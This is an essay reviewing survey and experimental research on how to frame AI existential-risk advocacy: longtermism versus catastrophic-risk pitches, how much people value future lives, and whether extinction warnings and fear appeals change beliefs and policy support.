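Longtermism was a view, while global catastrophic risk reduction was a field and effective altruism a movement. People more or less have to agree with a view about moral priorities to like it, but they can like a field that tries to prevent nuclear war without agreeing to anything controversial. The alternatives were also concrete. Almost everyone can picture a pandemic, but "positively influencing the long-term future" could mean nearly anything, including projects the reader would hate.

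The two framings also differed in time span. Rethink asked people to think about a future hundreds or thousands of years away but gave no date for the pandemics and wars, so readers could assume that these might happen to them. Work on global catastrophes benefits both present and future people, so those who liked it may have had either group in mind, or both.

If Rethink had swapped the forms of the two descriptions, longtermism could have been "a field that protects people in later centuries from pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technology", and its rival "the view that preventing global catastrophes is a key moral priority". Longtermism might well still have lost, but probably by a smaller margin.

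The largest omission concerns warnings about people alive today. The pitch in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* was that AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and no description in any of the three studies came close to that. The AI safety item that did so well in Britain promised research and regulation and didn't mention extinction, so its score of 6.00 isn't evidence that people respond well to being told they might die.

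David Moss, who oversees Rethink's survey work, acknowledged several of these problems when a reader asked why longtermism had done so badly. He suggested that the word may be unclear or may put people off because it sounds like an ideology, and that the description was more abstract than its rivals. The word can't be the whole explanation, because longtermism also did badly among people who saw only its description. Attitudes to the future may also have played a part. A smaller survey, Rethink Priorities' *Longtermism summary*, found less support for longtermist priorities among people who favoured the present over the future and among people who doubted that we can influence the future much. People with such doubts may care about later generations but see no point in a movement to help them.

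Moss also pointed out that each person in the British study rated every item, which encourages people to compare them. In real life, people usually hear one pitch at a time. Someone who gives longtermism a 4 when it is listed with pandemic preparedness might give it a 5 on its own. To estimate how many people each idea would attract, Rethink would have to show each person only one.

Rethink asked readers not to change their minds too much based on these pilots. The samples were only big enough to reveal fairly large differences, and a poor result for one description of longtermism doesn't mean every longtermist message would do badly. Another reader wondered whether criticism of short-term thinking might be more popular than longtermism itself. Moss thought that could work as an argument but doubted that a movement could be named after it.

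### The tests MacAskill cited in 2022

Rethink's earlier work shows how much the wording can matter. When MacAskill argued in 2022 that the two pitches did about equally well with the educated public, he quoted the three messages that had done best in Rethink's tests:

- One began with Covid, which had shown that "unforeseen events can have a devastating effect", and called for preparation against pandemics and "other risks which could threaten humanity's long-term future".
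- One admitted that any single threat may be unlikely in a given year, but warned that the odds of "your children or grandchildren" facing one of them were "uncomfortably high".
- One asked for "a good future not only for our children's children", and extended the same concern to "the children of their children".

MacAskill concluded that people quite like messages about threats to the future, even when the threats are vague and not especially likely. But someone who replied to him thought the messages about Covid and about the odds were mainly about risk, and that even the message about our children's children may have appealed to people because "ensure a good future" hints at danger. That reading of the tests supports Alexander.

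The tests support a middle position that neither MacAskill nor Alexander was defending, so neither reading is quite right. Two of the three messages mention children or grandchildren and so use the next-generation framing. The message about Covid mentions humanity's long-term future, but it opens with a disaster its readers were living through. None of the three appeals to concern for distant strangers for their own sake or includes a warning that everyone alive could die.

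The same research compared names for these dangers. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best, both a fair amount better than "existential risk". The strong result for "long-term risk" is odd, given how badly "longtermism" later did. Perhaps people don't mind the long term itself, but prefer phrases that describe a danger to phrases that describe a moral outlook. That would also explain why "global catastrophic risk reduction" has done well in both rounds of tests, but this is only a guess because the rounds used different questions.

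In 2022, Rethink asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, and AI came last, although MacAskill didn't think this meant much. Two years later, AI safety was at the top of the British list. ChatGPT had been released in between, but the two surveys also differed in country, question and list of alternatives. Rethink's earlier research didn't test any messages specifically about AI risk, so it offers no direct evidence on how to describe that risk.

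It is also difficult to check. MacAskill gave no sample sizes or scores, and the person who disputed his reading could find nothing about the tests on Rethink's website. In its Manifund funding proposal, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, Rethink listed these tests among its earlier work and said that more than 80% of its projects were private commissions, many of which it couldn't share. Some organisations may therefore have unpublished evidence about which pitch works.

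### Has anyone repeated the result or run a cleaner test?

Rethink's public follow-ups haven't repeated the comparison with longtermism. In an undated comment, Moss called longtermism "distinctively unpopular as a framing", but he was referring to the same research. He said Rethink was working on a study comparing pitches for AI and effective altruism, including what kinds of people each one recruits. The study would help with Zabel's question about recruitment, though neither pitch has to mention the long future.

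Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* is a much larger survey, with 4,890 US adults in its 2024 round. When people rated the importance of ten causes, existential risk and AI risk both ranked in the bottom half, behind causes such as cancer research and mental health. The order had barely changed when Rethink Priorities repeated the survey with about 5,600 people in early 2025. These results show how AI risk ranks against other causes, but they don't compare the two framings, which are different reasons to care about the same cause.

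*Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) tested only wordings for effective altruism, from slogans and single nouns to full sentences, but it is a useful model of how to test wording. In a survey of 1,453 US adults, slogans that contained "do good better" did worse than others, but they also differed from the others in many other ways. Rethink therefore tested two matched pairs on another 1,006 people, including "an evidence based way to do the most good" and "an evidence based way to do good better". People clearly preferred "the most good" in both pairs. Changing three words made a considerable difference, which is a reason for caution about the 2024 studies, where whole sentences differed.

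Searches of the published research have found no experiment that does the same for AI risk by changing only who is harmed. A few come close:

- *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes an experiment in which researchers reminded 248 people of the long future that extinction would rule out. The question was how bad extinction would be, which is a moral judgement and not a test of persuasion.
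- In *Responsibility to future generations*, a text about longtermism increased support for climate policy. The effects in that study were mostly small, and the researchers compared the text with a control, which can't show how it would do against a warning about people alive today.
- Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave 1,654 US parents a climate report, a letter from an unnamed future person, or a letter from their own future child. This separates strangers from family, but both letter writers live in the future.
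- *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and existential risk did worst. Its rivals were nearer harms, such as lost jobs and harm to children.

A cleaner experiment would be easy to write. Two groups would read one sentence saying that uncontrolled AI might wipe out humanity and another saying that companies should have to pass independent safety tests. Between those sentences, one group would read "Everyone alive would die, including you and your family", and the other would read "All the generations who could have come after us would never live". Researchers would then ask both groups, and a third group that had read nothing, whether they supported the testing law.

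The experiment would need about 3,500 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 73% support for the law. With 700 per message, the number who rated each description in Rethink's study of causes, it could reliably detect only gaps of about seven points or more. A small study could therefore find no difference even if the choice of message mattered in a close vote.

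Even this design would vary only the emphasis. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so someone who reads about lost generations can work out that they would die too. To change who is harmed, researchers would have to move the disaster to a date such as 2300, when all of today's readers will be dead. People might then care less because the victims are strangers, or because they don't believe anyone can predict AI that far ahead. Few advocates would have a use for the answer, since they are warning about a disaster they expect within decades.

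## How much do people care about those who will live in the future?

Longtermism came last in Rethink's British study. The simplest explanation would be that people don't care much about anyone born centuries from now, in which case no rewording would make the long-future framing persuasive. Economists began collecting evidence on this long before the word "longtermism" existed, because governments have to choose between saving lives now and saving them later.

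### Trading lives now against lives later

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reported on telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households. In a typical question, an interviewer described pollution that would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes, which would save either the 100 lives now or the 200 lives later. The interviewer then varied the offer and asked again. Other households faced the same kind of choice over periods from 5 to 100 years.

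The median respondent treated one life saved today as worth about 44 lives saved in a century. To turn this into a yearly discount rate r, we need the rate at which 1 grows to 44 over 100 years:

(1 + r)^100 = 44, so r = 44^(1/100) − 1 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9% a year.

The same calculation gives much higher rates over shorter periods.

| Years until the later lives are saved | Later lives worth one life today | Yearly discount rate |
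|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 18% |
| 10 | 3 | 12% |
| 25 | 6 | 7% |
| 50 | 11 | 5% |
| 100 | 44 | 4% |

How much lives in the far future count depends heavily on whether the discount rate keeps falling after the first century. If it stayed at 3.9%, one life today would be worth 44^10, or about 2.7 × 10^16, lives in 1,000 years. Bostrom's 10^16 future people would together count for less than one person now if they all lived that far away. Cropper and colleagues also fitted a formula in which the rate keeps falling, and one life today is worth roughly T^0.8 lives in T years. That is about 40 lives after a century and 250 after a millennium. Nobody asked the respondents about a millennium, so we can't tell from their answers which calculation is closer to what they would have said.

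Respondents also disagreed widely. When asked to choose between a programme that would save 100 lives now and one that would save 7,000 in a century, 47% still chose the first. About 10% chose the later programme even when it would save fewer people.

In the Washington area, where the later lives were 25 to 100 years away, interviewers asked people who always chose the present to explain why. About 32% said that people should live day by day, 31% that technology would provide other ways to save people later, and 15% that the future is uncertain. Only 6.5% said that the life they saved might be their own or a relative's.

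Nearly half of these people therefore gave a reason that doesn't imply that later lives matter less. Some thought later generations would have the technology to manage without help, and others doubted that the promised lives would be saved. The first reason hardly applies to extinction, since nobody would be left to invent a remedy. The second is a more serious problem for advocates, who already have to defend a forecast about AI.

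Parents with children under 18 at home discounted future lives more heavily than other people did over delays of 25 years or longer. Cropper and colleagues suggest that these parents want to protect their children during childhood. Mentioning an audience's children may therefore draw attention to the next few years rather than to later generations.

Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that these results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Many of the versions he tried revealed no preference for people alive now. Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, describe one version that Frederick gave to American voters and students. Respondents could save either 300 lives in their own generation and none later, or 100 lives in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. They chose the even split 80% of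 the time.

Cropper's typical respondent should have chosen the other programme. If generations are 25 years apart, the even split is worth 100 + 100/6 + 100/11 by the table's figures, or about 126 present lives, far less than 300. Frederick's question probably drew a different answer for several reasons. "Your grandchildren's generation" sounds like family, while "100 years from now" sounds like strangers. Without a date, people may also think less about future technology. An even split also looks fair, and people who wanted to favour the present only slightly had no option for that. So neither the 80% nor the 44 lives is a true measure of how much people care about the future.

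Graham and colleagues put a similar question to nearly 10,000 British adults in a random national sample. People chose among three policies that distributed benefits differently across the same three generations. Only a minority chose the policy that most benefited their own generation, whether the benefit was lives saved or protection from floods. This is good evidence that people care about the next two generations, but it can't show whether they feel the same about strangers in the year 2500.

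### Agreeing that future people matter

In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) asked 499 US adults to place the present generation and each of the next 50 in an inner, middle or outer ring of moral concern, or outside all three. The average respondent stopped caring after 28 generations, or about 700 years if a generation is 25 years. On average, respondents said elected officials should consider about 16 generations, or 400 years, when making laws.

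The bar for concern was low, because even the outermost ring counted. The average of 28 generations also describes few respondents. The standard deviation was 21 generations, close to the largest possible for that average on a scale from 0 to 50. Many respondents must have stopped caring quite early, while many others still cared at or near the end of the list.

Law and colleagues asked another 499 people to guess the average American's answers. They guessed 21 generations for moral concern and 13 for government decisions, both well below the real averages. Two of the researchers wrote in Good Good Good's *New study* (2026) that people rarely discuss this concern in conversation, the media or politics, which may be why others underestimate it. Advocates who assume an audience will find talk of future generations strange could be making the same mistake.

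Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) use a much stricter measure. People rate seven statements from 0 to 100, once for each of four dates between 1,000 and 1,000,000 years from now. One is almost identical to Rethink's description of longtermism. A person counts as impartial between near and distant generations only if their ratings average more than 75 for the nearest date and stay at that level for the later ones.

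*Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) reports responses to these statements from 1,000 adults, weighted to match the US population, of whom 22.6% met the standard. That is a large share for a view that few people have heard of, though agreeing with it on a slider commits respondents to nothing.

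*The case for longtermism* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) found a similar share, about 25%, across four studies with 4,451 participants. These people were more worried about climate change and more supportive of policies against it, apparently because they felt responsible for distant generations. In a companion paper with 4,032 participants, *Caring for present and future generations alike* (2024), the same researchers found that people with longtermist beliefs also have more moral regard for people alive now. If so, the people most open to an appeal to the long future would probably also be moved by a warning about present lives. An advocate who uses both may therefore reach fewer additional people than the 25% figure suggests.

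People outside the United States also care about later generations. In The Akron Legal News, researchers describe two short exercises, one about collective responsibility and the other about individual responsibility. Both increased moral concern for future generations, and the effect held across the United States, Britain, Australia, Argentina, South Africa and the Philippines.

According to the Environmental Law Institute, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed more than 500 legal academics about how far the law can and should protect future people. They have also surveyed laypeople. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), they report that both groups want the law to protect the long-term future much more than it does, whatever their gender, culture or politics.

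According to a summary on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, the gap between current and desired protection was larger for people in the far future than for any other group in the survey, including animals and foreigners. Respondents could still want more protection for living people than for people in the far future. For example, someone might rate current protection at 8 out of 10 for living people and 1 for people in the far future, and want 9 and 6. The gap would be one point for the living and five for people in the far future, but this respondent would still give the living more protection.

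People also seem to care about humanity's survival itself. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of 185 Americans and 70% of 143 Chinese adults thought extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the others called it neither good nor bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first two are close to the long-future framing, and participants endorsed them without hearing an argument for longtermism.

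Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* that people prefer a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. That preference is hard to explain if people care only about how many people get to live good lives.

So most listeners don't reject the basic moral premise of a long-future appeal, which is that future people matter. An advocate who spends a speech arguing for it may be telling the audience something it already believes.

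### Ranking future people above present needs

Support for reducing extinction risk is much weaker when people have to rank it against other goals. Among the 185 Americans in the first study by Coleman and colleagues, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The researchers later asked another 251 Americans to rank that goal against seven others. It came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Rankings varied more for extinction than for any other item, so some people probably put it first despite its low average.

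American and Chinese respondents also said how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be the top priority. The median American estimated the chance at 5% but required 30%. The median Chinese respondent estimated it at 15% and required 40%. Someone who gave as much weight to future lives as Bostrom does would require a far lower chance.

Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of moving people closer to this kind of reasoning. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This question lowered the median probability at which people would make preventing human extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. Yet when people divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare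 and education, the two groups barely differed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), they averaged 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it.

In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants took a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying an event's probability by the size of its consequences. Most got at least two of three practice problems right, and the researchers told them to use the method in their answers. The lesson didn't change their priorities or the chance of extinction they required, but it lowered their median estimate of the actual chance from 12% to 5%.

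These results give reason to doubt pitches that depend on very large numbers. People can learn the arithmetic, and even lower their stated threshold, without ranking extinction any higher. But the city question compared a million deaths with everyone's death and didn't mention later generations, so it didn't test appeals to humanity's long future.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* tested a version of Parfit's comparison in which the middle outcome is a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity. According to a summary by co-author Stefan Schubert, people didn't usually see extinction as uniquely bad, but more of them did when prompted to think about the long term. In another of the paper's studies, with 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51). On average, though, they expected the future to be only about as good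 as the present. An appeal to the long future may therefore also need to persuade people that the future will be good, since someone who expects it to be grim has less reason to mind losing it, however many people would live in it.

### Paying a cost for future people

Law, Gittle and colleagues found that between 70% and 87% of Americans supported each of 20 laws and institutions meant to protect future generations. But the researchers had chosen these as the most popular of 50 ideas, and many would require almost no sacrifice from ordinary voters, such as a United Nations conference or training sessions for political leaders. A few, like a retirement age of 75 for federal judges, may be popular for reasons that have little to do with future people.

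The least popular was an act to replace fossil fuels with renewable energy, which would require more sacrifice than most of the others. Although 70% of Americans supported it, only 48% of Republicans did. Partisan feeling about climate change could explain that result as easily as the sacrifice involved, so the survey doesn't show how much people would give up for later generations.

Law, Gittle and colleagues also tested whether a longtermist argument could increase support. In an exercise adapted from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, they asked people to imagine dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and hearing a child who will soon walk there. They asked whether people would pick up the pieces, and whether it matters if the child cuts herself in a week, a decade or a century. They then presented the argument that future lives matter as much as present ones, and finally asked people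 to write about what they could do for those who come later.

In a pilot with 975 people recruited online, the exercise increased both concern for future generations and support for ten moderately popular policies. When the researchers repeated it with a nationally representative sample of 1,004, concern rose by about a third of a standard deviation, but support rose by only 0.06 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. With both samples combined, the effect on support was small but positive, at 0.13. Because the control group read nothing, this doesn't show that the exercise works better than a plain description of the policies.

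The researchers had more success with a simpler message. In an experiment, 796 Americans first guessed how many other Americans supported each of ten policies, and their guesses were about 30 percentage points too low. Some then saw the real figures, which increased their own support. Advocates may therefore benefit from adding "most people want this" to a long-future appeal, provided it is true of the policy. None of the 20 proposals in the national survey concerned AI, so quoting those percentages for the testing law would be misleading.

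The gap between principles and policies appears in other countries too. In a cross-cultural survey, Hironuma and Kobayashi (2026) found that people endorsed moral principles about later generations more readily than the concrete policies that would put them into practice. They recommend a two-step strategy, which fits what happened with the broken glass, where advocates who win the moral argument must still argue for the policy. The testing law has an advantage here because AI companies would bear most of its cost.

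People's willingness to make sacrifices for later generations also depends on whose descendants benefit. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) describes experiments with a game in which players choose between a selfish option and a sustainable one that helps later generations at some sacrifice to themselves. With 1,393 people in arbitrary groups, and again with 1,781 in a study of Japan and China, players were more willing to make the sacrifice when the beneficiaries would belong to their own group, and more selfish when the benefits would go to the other group. Feeling responsible for later generations partly explained the generosity towards future members of a player's own group. These results are a problem for appeals to humanity's long future, which are usually made on behalf of humanity as a whole, because most of the people a listener is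 asked to protect will be someone else's descendants.

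## Does warning that AI could kill everyone change minds?

A warning that AI could kill everyone doesn't require listeners to care about other people's descendants, but they still have to believe it. Since 2020, researchers have tested messages about AI catastrophe on more than 15,000 people, and in most of the studies, people thought disaster was somewhat more likely after receiving the message. There is weaker evidence that the messages make people want action. None of these studies compared the warning with an appeal to concern for future generations.

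### Experiments with a control group

Critics of extinction warnings complain that such warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

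The existential headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in an experiment with 3,000 Americans in February 2024 and by 0.25 points in one with 4,800 Americans that June. On a scale from 1 to 10, also used in June, they rose by 0.31 points, only about half as much relative to the length of the scale. That rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The effect is probably real, but it is small and depends on how researchers ask the question.

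The experiments showed no consistent sign that warnings about existential risks distract people from AI's immediate harms. In February, people who had read about existential risks also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In May, with 1,500 British and 1,500 American participants, headlines about existential risks lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10, but the drop didn't recur in June. Every group thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones. Advocates who talk about extinction probably aren't drawing attention away from deepfakes or lost jobs, though their audiences will still find those easier to believe in.

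These results all concern beliefs. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna also asked people about policies. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI. All three articles explained that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. One focused only on the danger, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

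The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

The articles ranked differently when Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three increased support compared with the control group. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three could easily be due to chance. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest among readers of the frightening article. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would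 look for more information or start a conversation about the risks.

So the message that alarmed people most wasn't clearly the best at winning support for a regulator. Johanna urges caution about the results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, and the articles may have differed in other ways, such as how well they explained the danger.

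A single frightening sentence may do little by itself to change people's views of AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, before ChatGPT. One group read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Their support for AI averaged 2.41 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.50 in the control group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Pictures of menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films also had no clear effect by themselves. But support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw both the sentence and the pictures.

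Full articles have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 American adults, some read a 405-word mock news article on AI's risks, some read one on its benefits, and the rest read only a definition of AI. On scales from 1 to 7, the article on risks made people 0.80 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to jobs, health care, education and daily life, but raised the importance they attached to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article on benefits didn't reduce the demand for regulation. The experiment didn't test extinction warnings, since the article on risks was mostly about errors, surveillance and unfeeling machines, but it suggests that a message that changes beliefs considerably may have a much smaller effect on what people want from government.

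### Asking the same people before and after

Other researchers have asked people the same questions before and after a message, with no control group. This can exaggerate the message's effect, because people who answer twice within a few minutes can often guess how the researchers expect their answers to change.

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of these dangers, tested ten news articles and videos in December 2022, showing each to 50 people in the United States or the Netherlands. The 500 participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by about 5 percentage points more than articles did.

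In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and 350 Americans. The largest rise in the average estimate, 11 points, came from Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* arguing that the only solution was to shut AI development down. An essay by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy in the same magazine raised it by only about 4 points. The Observatory suggested that items from trusted outlets have more effect. Over 80% of participants placed some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But trust in the outlet can't explain the gap between the two *Time* essays, and a Fox News video raised estimates about as much as an article in *The Economist*. With 50 people per item, a few unusual answers can change how the items rank.

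The same surveys included questions about a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports that the share who wanted AI companies to pause rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the companies didn't act rose from 22% to 35%. Support ended up highest, at 54% for a voluntary pause, among people who had watched interviews on CNN and CNBC about why AI needed such a pause. Yudkowsky's essay did more to convince people that AI might kill everyone, but in it he demanded something more drastic than the six-month pause.

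In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event, which consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which Greg Kestin raised objections, and audience questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

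The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, though 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most.

| How much people had heard about the risk before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
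| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't catching up with the others. They may have been hearing the arguments for the first time, while people who knew the arguments well had already taken them into account. The drop among experts comes from only two people and may be due to chance.

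This audience was very unlike the general public, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who dislike hearing about universal death were unlikely to attend an event with that title, and some who disliked the talk may have left without filling in the second survey. The speaker, Soares, was also one of the researchers. Still, most of the newcomers became more worried and none became less worried, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that "everyone dies" makes people stop listening.

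*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll by AI Impacts, found that short written arguments had a much weaker effect. Each participant estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the chance again. Estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Of the 500 participants, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest didn't change it.

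One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, only a claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and people rated it the third most compelling. Some of the changes in estimates must therefore be noise. For instance, people who answered with a slider changed their answers more often, perhaps because they couldn't find their earlier position again.

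The argument from expert opinion, which advocates often use, performed worst. A reader of the results offered a plausible reason. The argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, but participants' initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who had guessed 20% might find the experts' figure reassuring. Nanda's 1% and Hubinger's 10% could also reassure an audience that already thinks the risk is higher.

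Objections mattered even more than the choice of argument. In its first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. The sample was tiny, but public advocates can expect opponents to answer them. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* describes an audience that seemed more sceptical after Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that the danger was real and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the result is weak evidence. Nearly all the other studies measured the effect of warnings that nobody contradicted.

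### Why some people reject the warning

Pollsters have asked people whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Kestin and Soares report that in polls with the same wording, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. These figures include people who already held that view, so they don't show how many people the statement persuaded.

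In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, David Moss and Lance Bush categorized the reasons 342 Americans gave for rejecting the statement. Each person could give more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% |
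| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection was partly a response to the wording. To convey how serious the danger is, the statement ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison many people thought absurd. One wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among dissenters younger than the median age of 30, 43% said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older dissenters.

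Many people who said that AI wasn't a threat yet seemed to think this settled the matter, and didn't explain why nobody needed to prepare. An advocate could reply that safety tests take years to develop and have to be ready before the dangerous systems are, without claiming that disaster is close. A stronger warning about everyone dying would not answer them, because they doubted when the danger would come rather than how bad it would be.

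Some dissenters also wanted AI watched or regulated. One thought governments using AI against their own people were a much greater danger than out-of-control machines. So people who reject a statement about extinction may still support a measure like the testing law.

### Do people push away thoughts of death?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, to explain why extinction warnings might fail. According to the theory, people know they will die and control the resulting anxiety by maintaining their self-esteem and a shared view of the world that makes life seem meaningful. When something reminds them of death, they defend both. They may avoid or dismiss the reminder, and they may cling harder to what they already believed.

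If that is right, the present-generation framing has a serious defect, because "you and everyone you know will die" is a very direct reminder of death. A reader who trusts technology might respond by trusting it more, and one who dislikes government might like a new regulator even less. The warning also implies the loss of the children, country and works that people hope will outlive them, which, according to the theory, help make death bearable. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concludes that most people will probably dismiss such messages, and that people who work on AI safety fail to notice this because they, unlike most people, can face them.

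The research behind the theory is much less secure than it once looked. In a typical experiment, some participants write about what will happen to them when they die, and others write about something unpleasant or neutral. Both groups then judge someone who praises or criticises their country. In 2010, Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between being reminded of death and responding defensively, equivalent to about three quarters of a standard deviation. That would be a large effect for a few minutes of writing, but averages of published studies tend to be too high because experiments that find no effect are published less often.

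A project called Many Labs 4 then repeated one of the classic experiments in 21 laboratories. In the original, thinking about their own death strengthened American students' preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. The repeat found an effect close to zero, even in laboratories that had followed advice from experts on the theory. Some supporters of the theory disputed how the project had selected its data. Even so, we can't assume that a reminder of death reliably makes people defensive.

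The studies of AI don't fit the theory well either. If readers dismissed the danger to protect themselves, their estimates of it should have stayed the same or fallen. They rose in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, and in Johanna's, the most frightening article raised them most. That article also left fewer people at the bottom of the scale, where someone in denial would be.

Defenders of the theory could reply that a few people may become defensive even if the average moves the other way, and most of these studies can't rule that out. They could also reply that, according to the theory, people defend their view of the world mainly after they have stopped thinking about death. Researchers usually distract people with an unrelated task first, but in most studies of AI warnings, participants answered questions straight away. To look for a delayed reaction, researchers would have to question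 people again after a distraction, and ask about nationalism or faith in technology as well as AI.

The reasons people gave for rejecting the center's statement can't settle whether death anxiety played a part. Few people would say they reject a warning because it frightens them, and Rethink Priorities points out that stated reasons may be rationalisations. But disbelief alone explains most of these answers, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* itself gives two simpler explanations than death anxiety for why people find the danger hard to believe. People underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with events that resemble nothing in their own lives.

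### Fear works better with a believable remedy

Health campaigners have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in warnings about smoking, disease and similar dangers. In an influential account, the communication researcher Kim Witte argues that people who receive such a warning first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it is, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can deal with the danger try to do so, while those who feel helpless try to get rid of their fear by denying the danger or not thinking about it.

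A reader of the pitch for the testing law could therefore believe the warning about extinction and still do nothing, because they think companies would cheat on the tests or no legislator would listen to them. A smoker can stop buying cigarettes, but hardly anyone can make AI safe on their own, so it may be harder to persuade people that they can do something about AI than about most of the dangers in this research.

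In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour an average of 0.29 standard deviations further in the intended direction than messages with less fear or none. The effect was larger when the message told people that they could take the recommended action and that it would help. They found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired, even when messages lacked this reassurance. This supports Witte's advice to include a remedy, but not the prediction that fear without one will drive people into denial.

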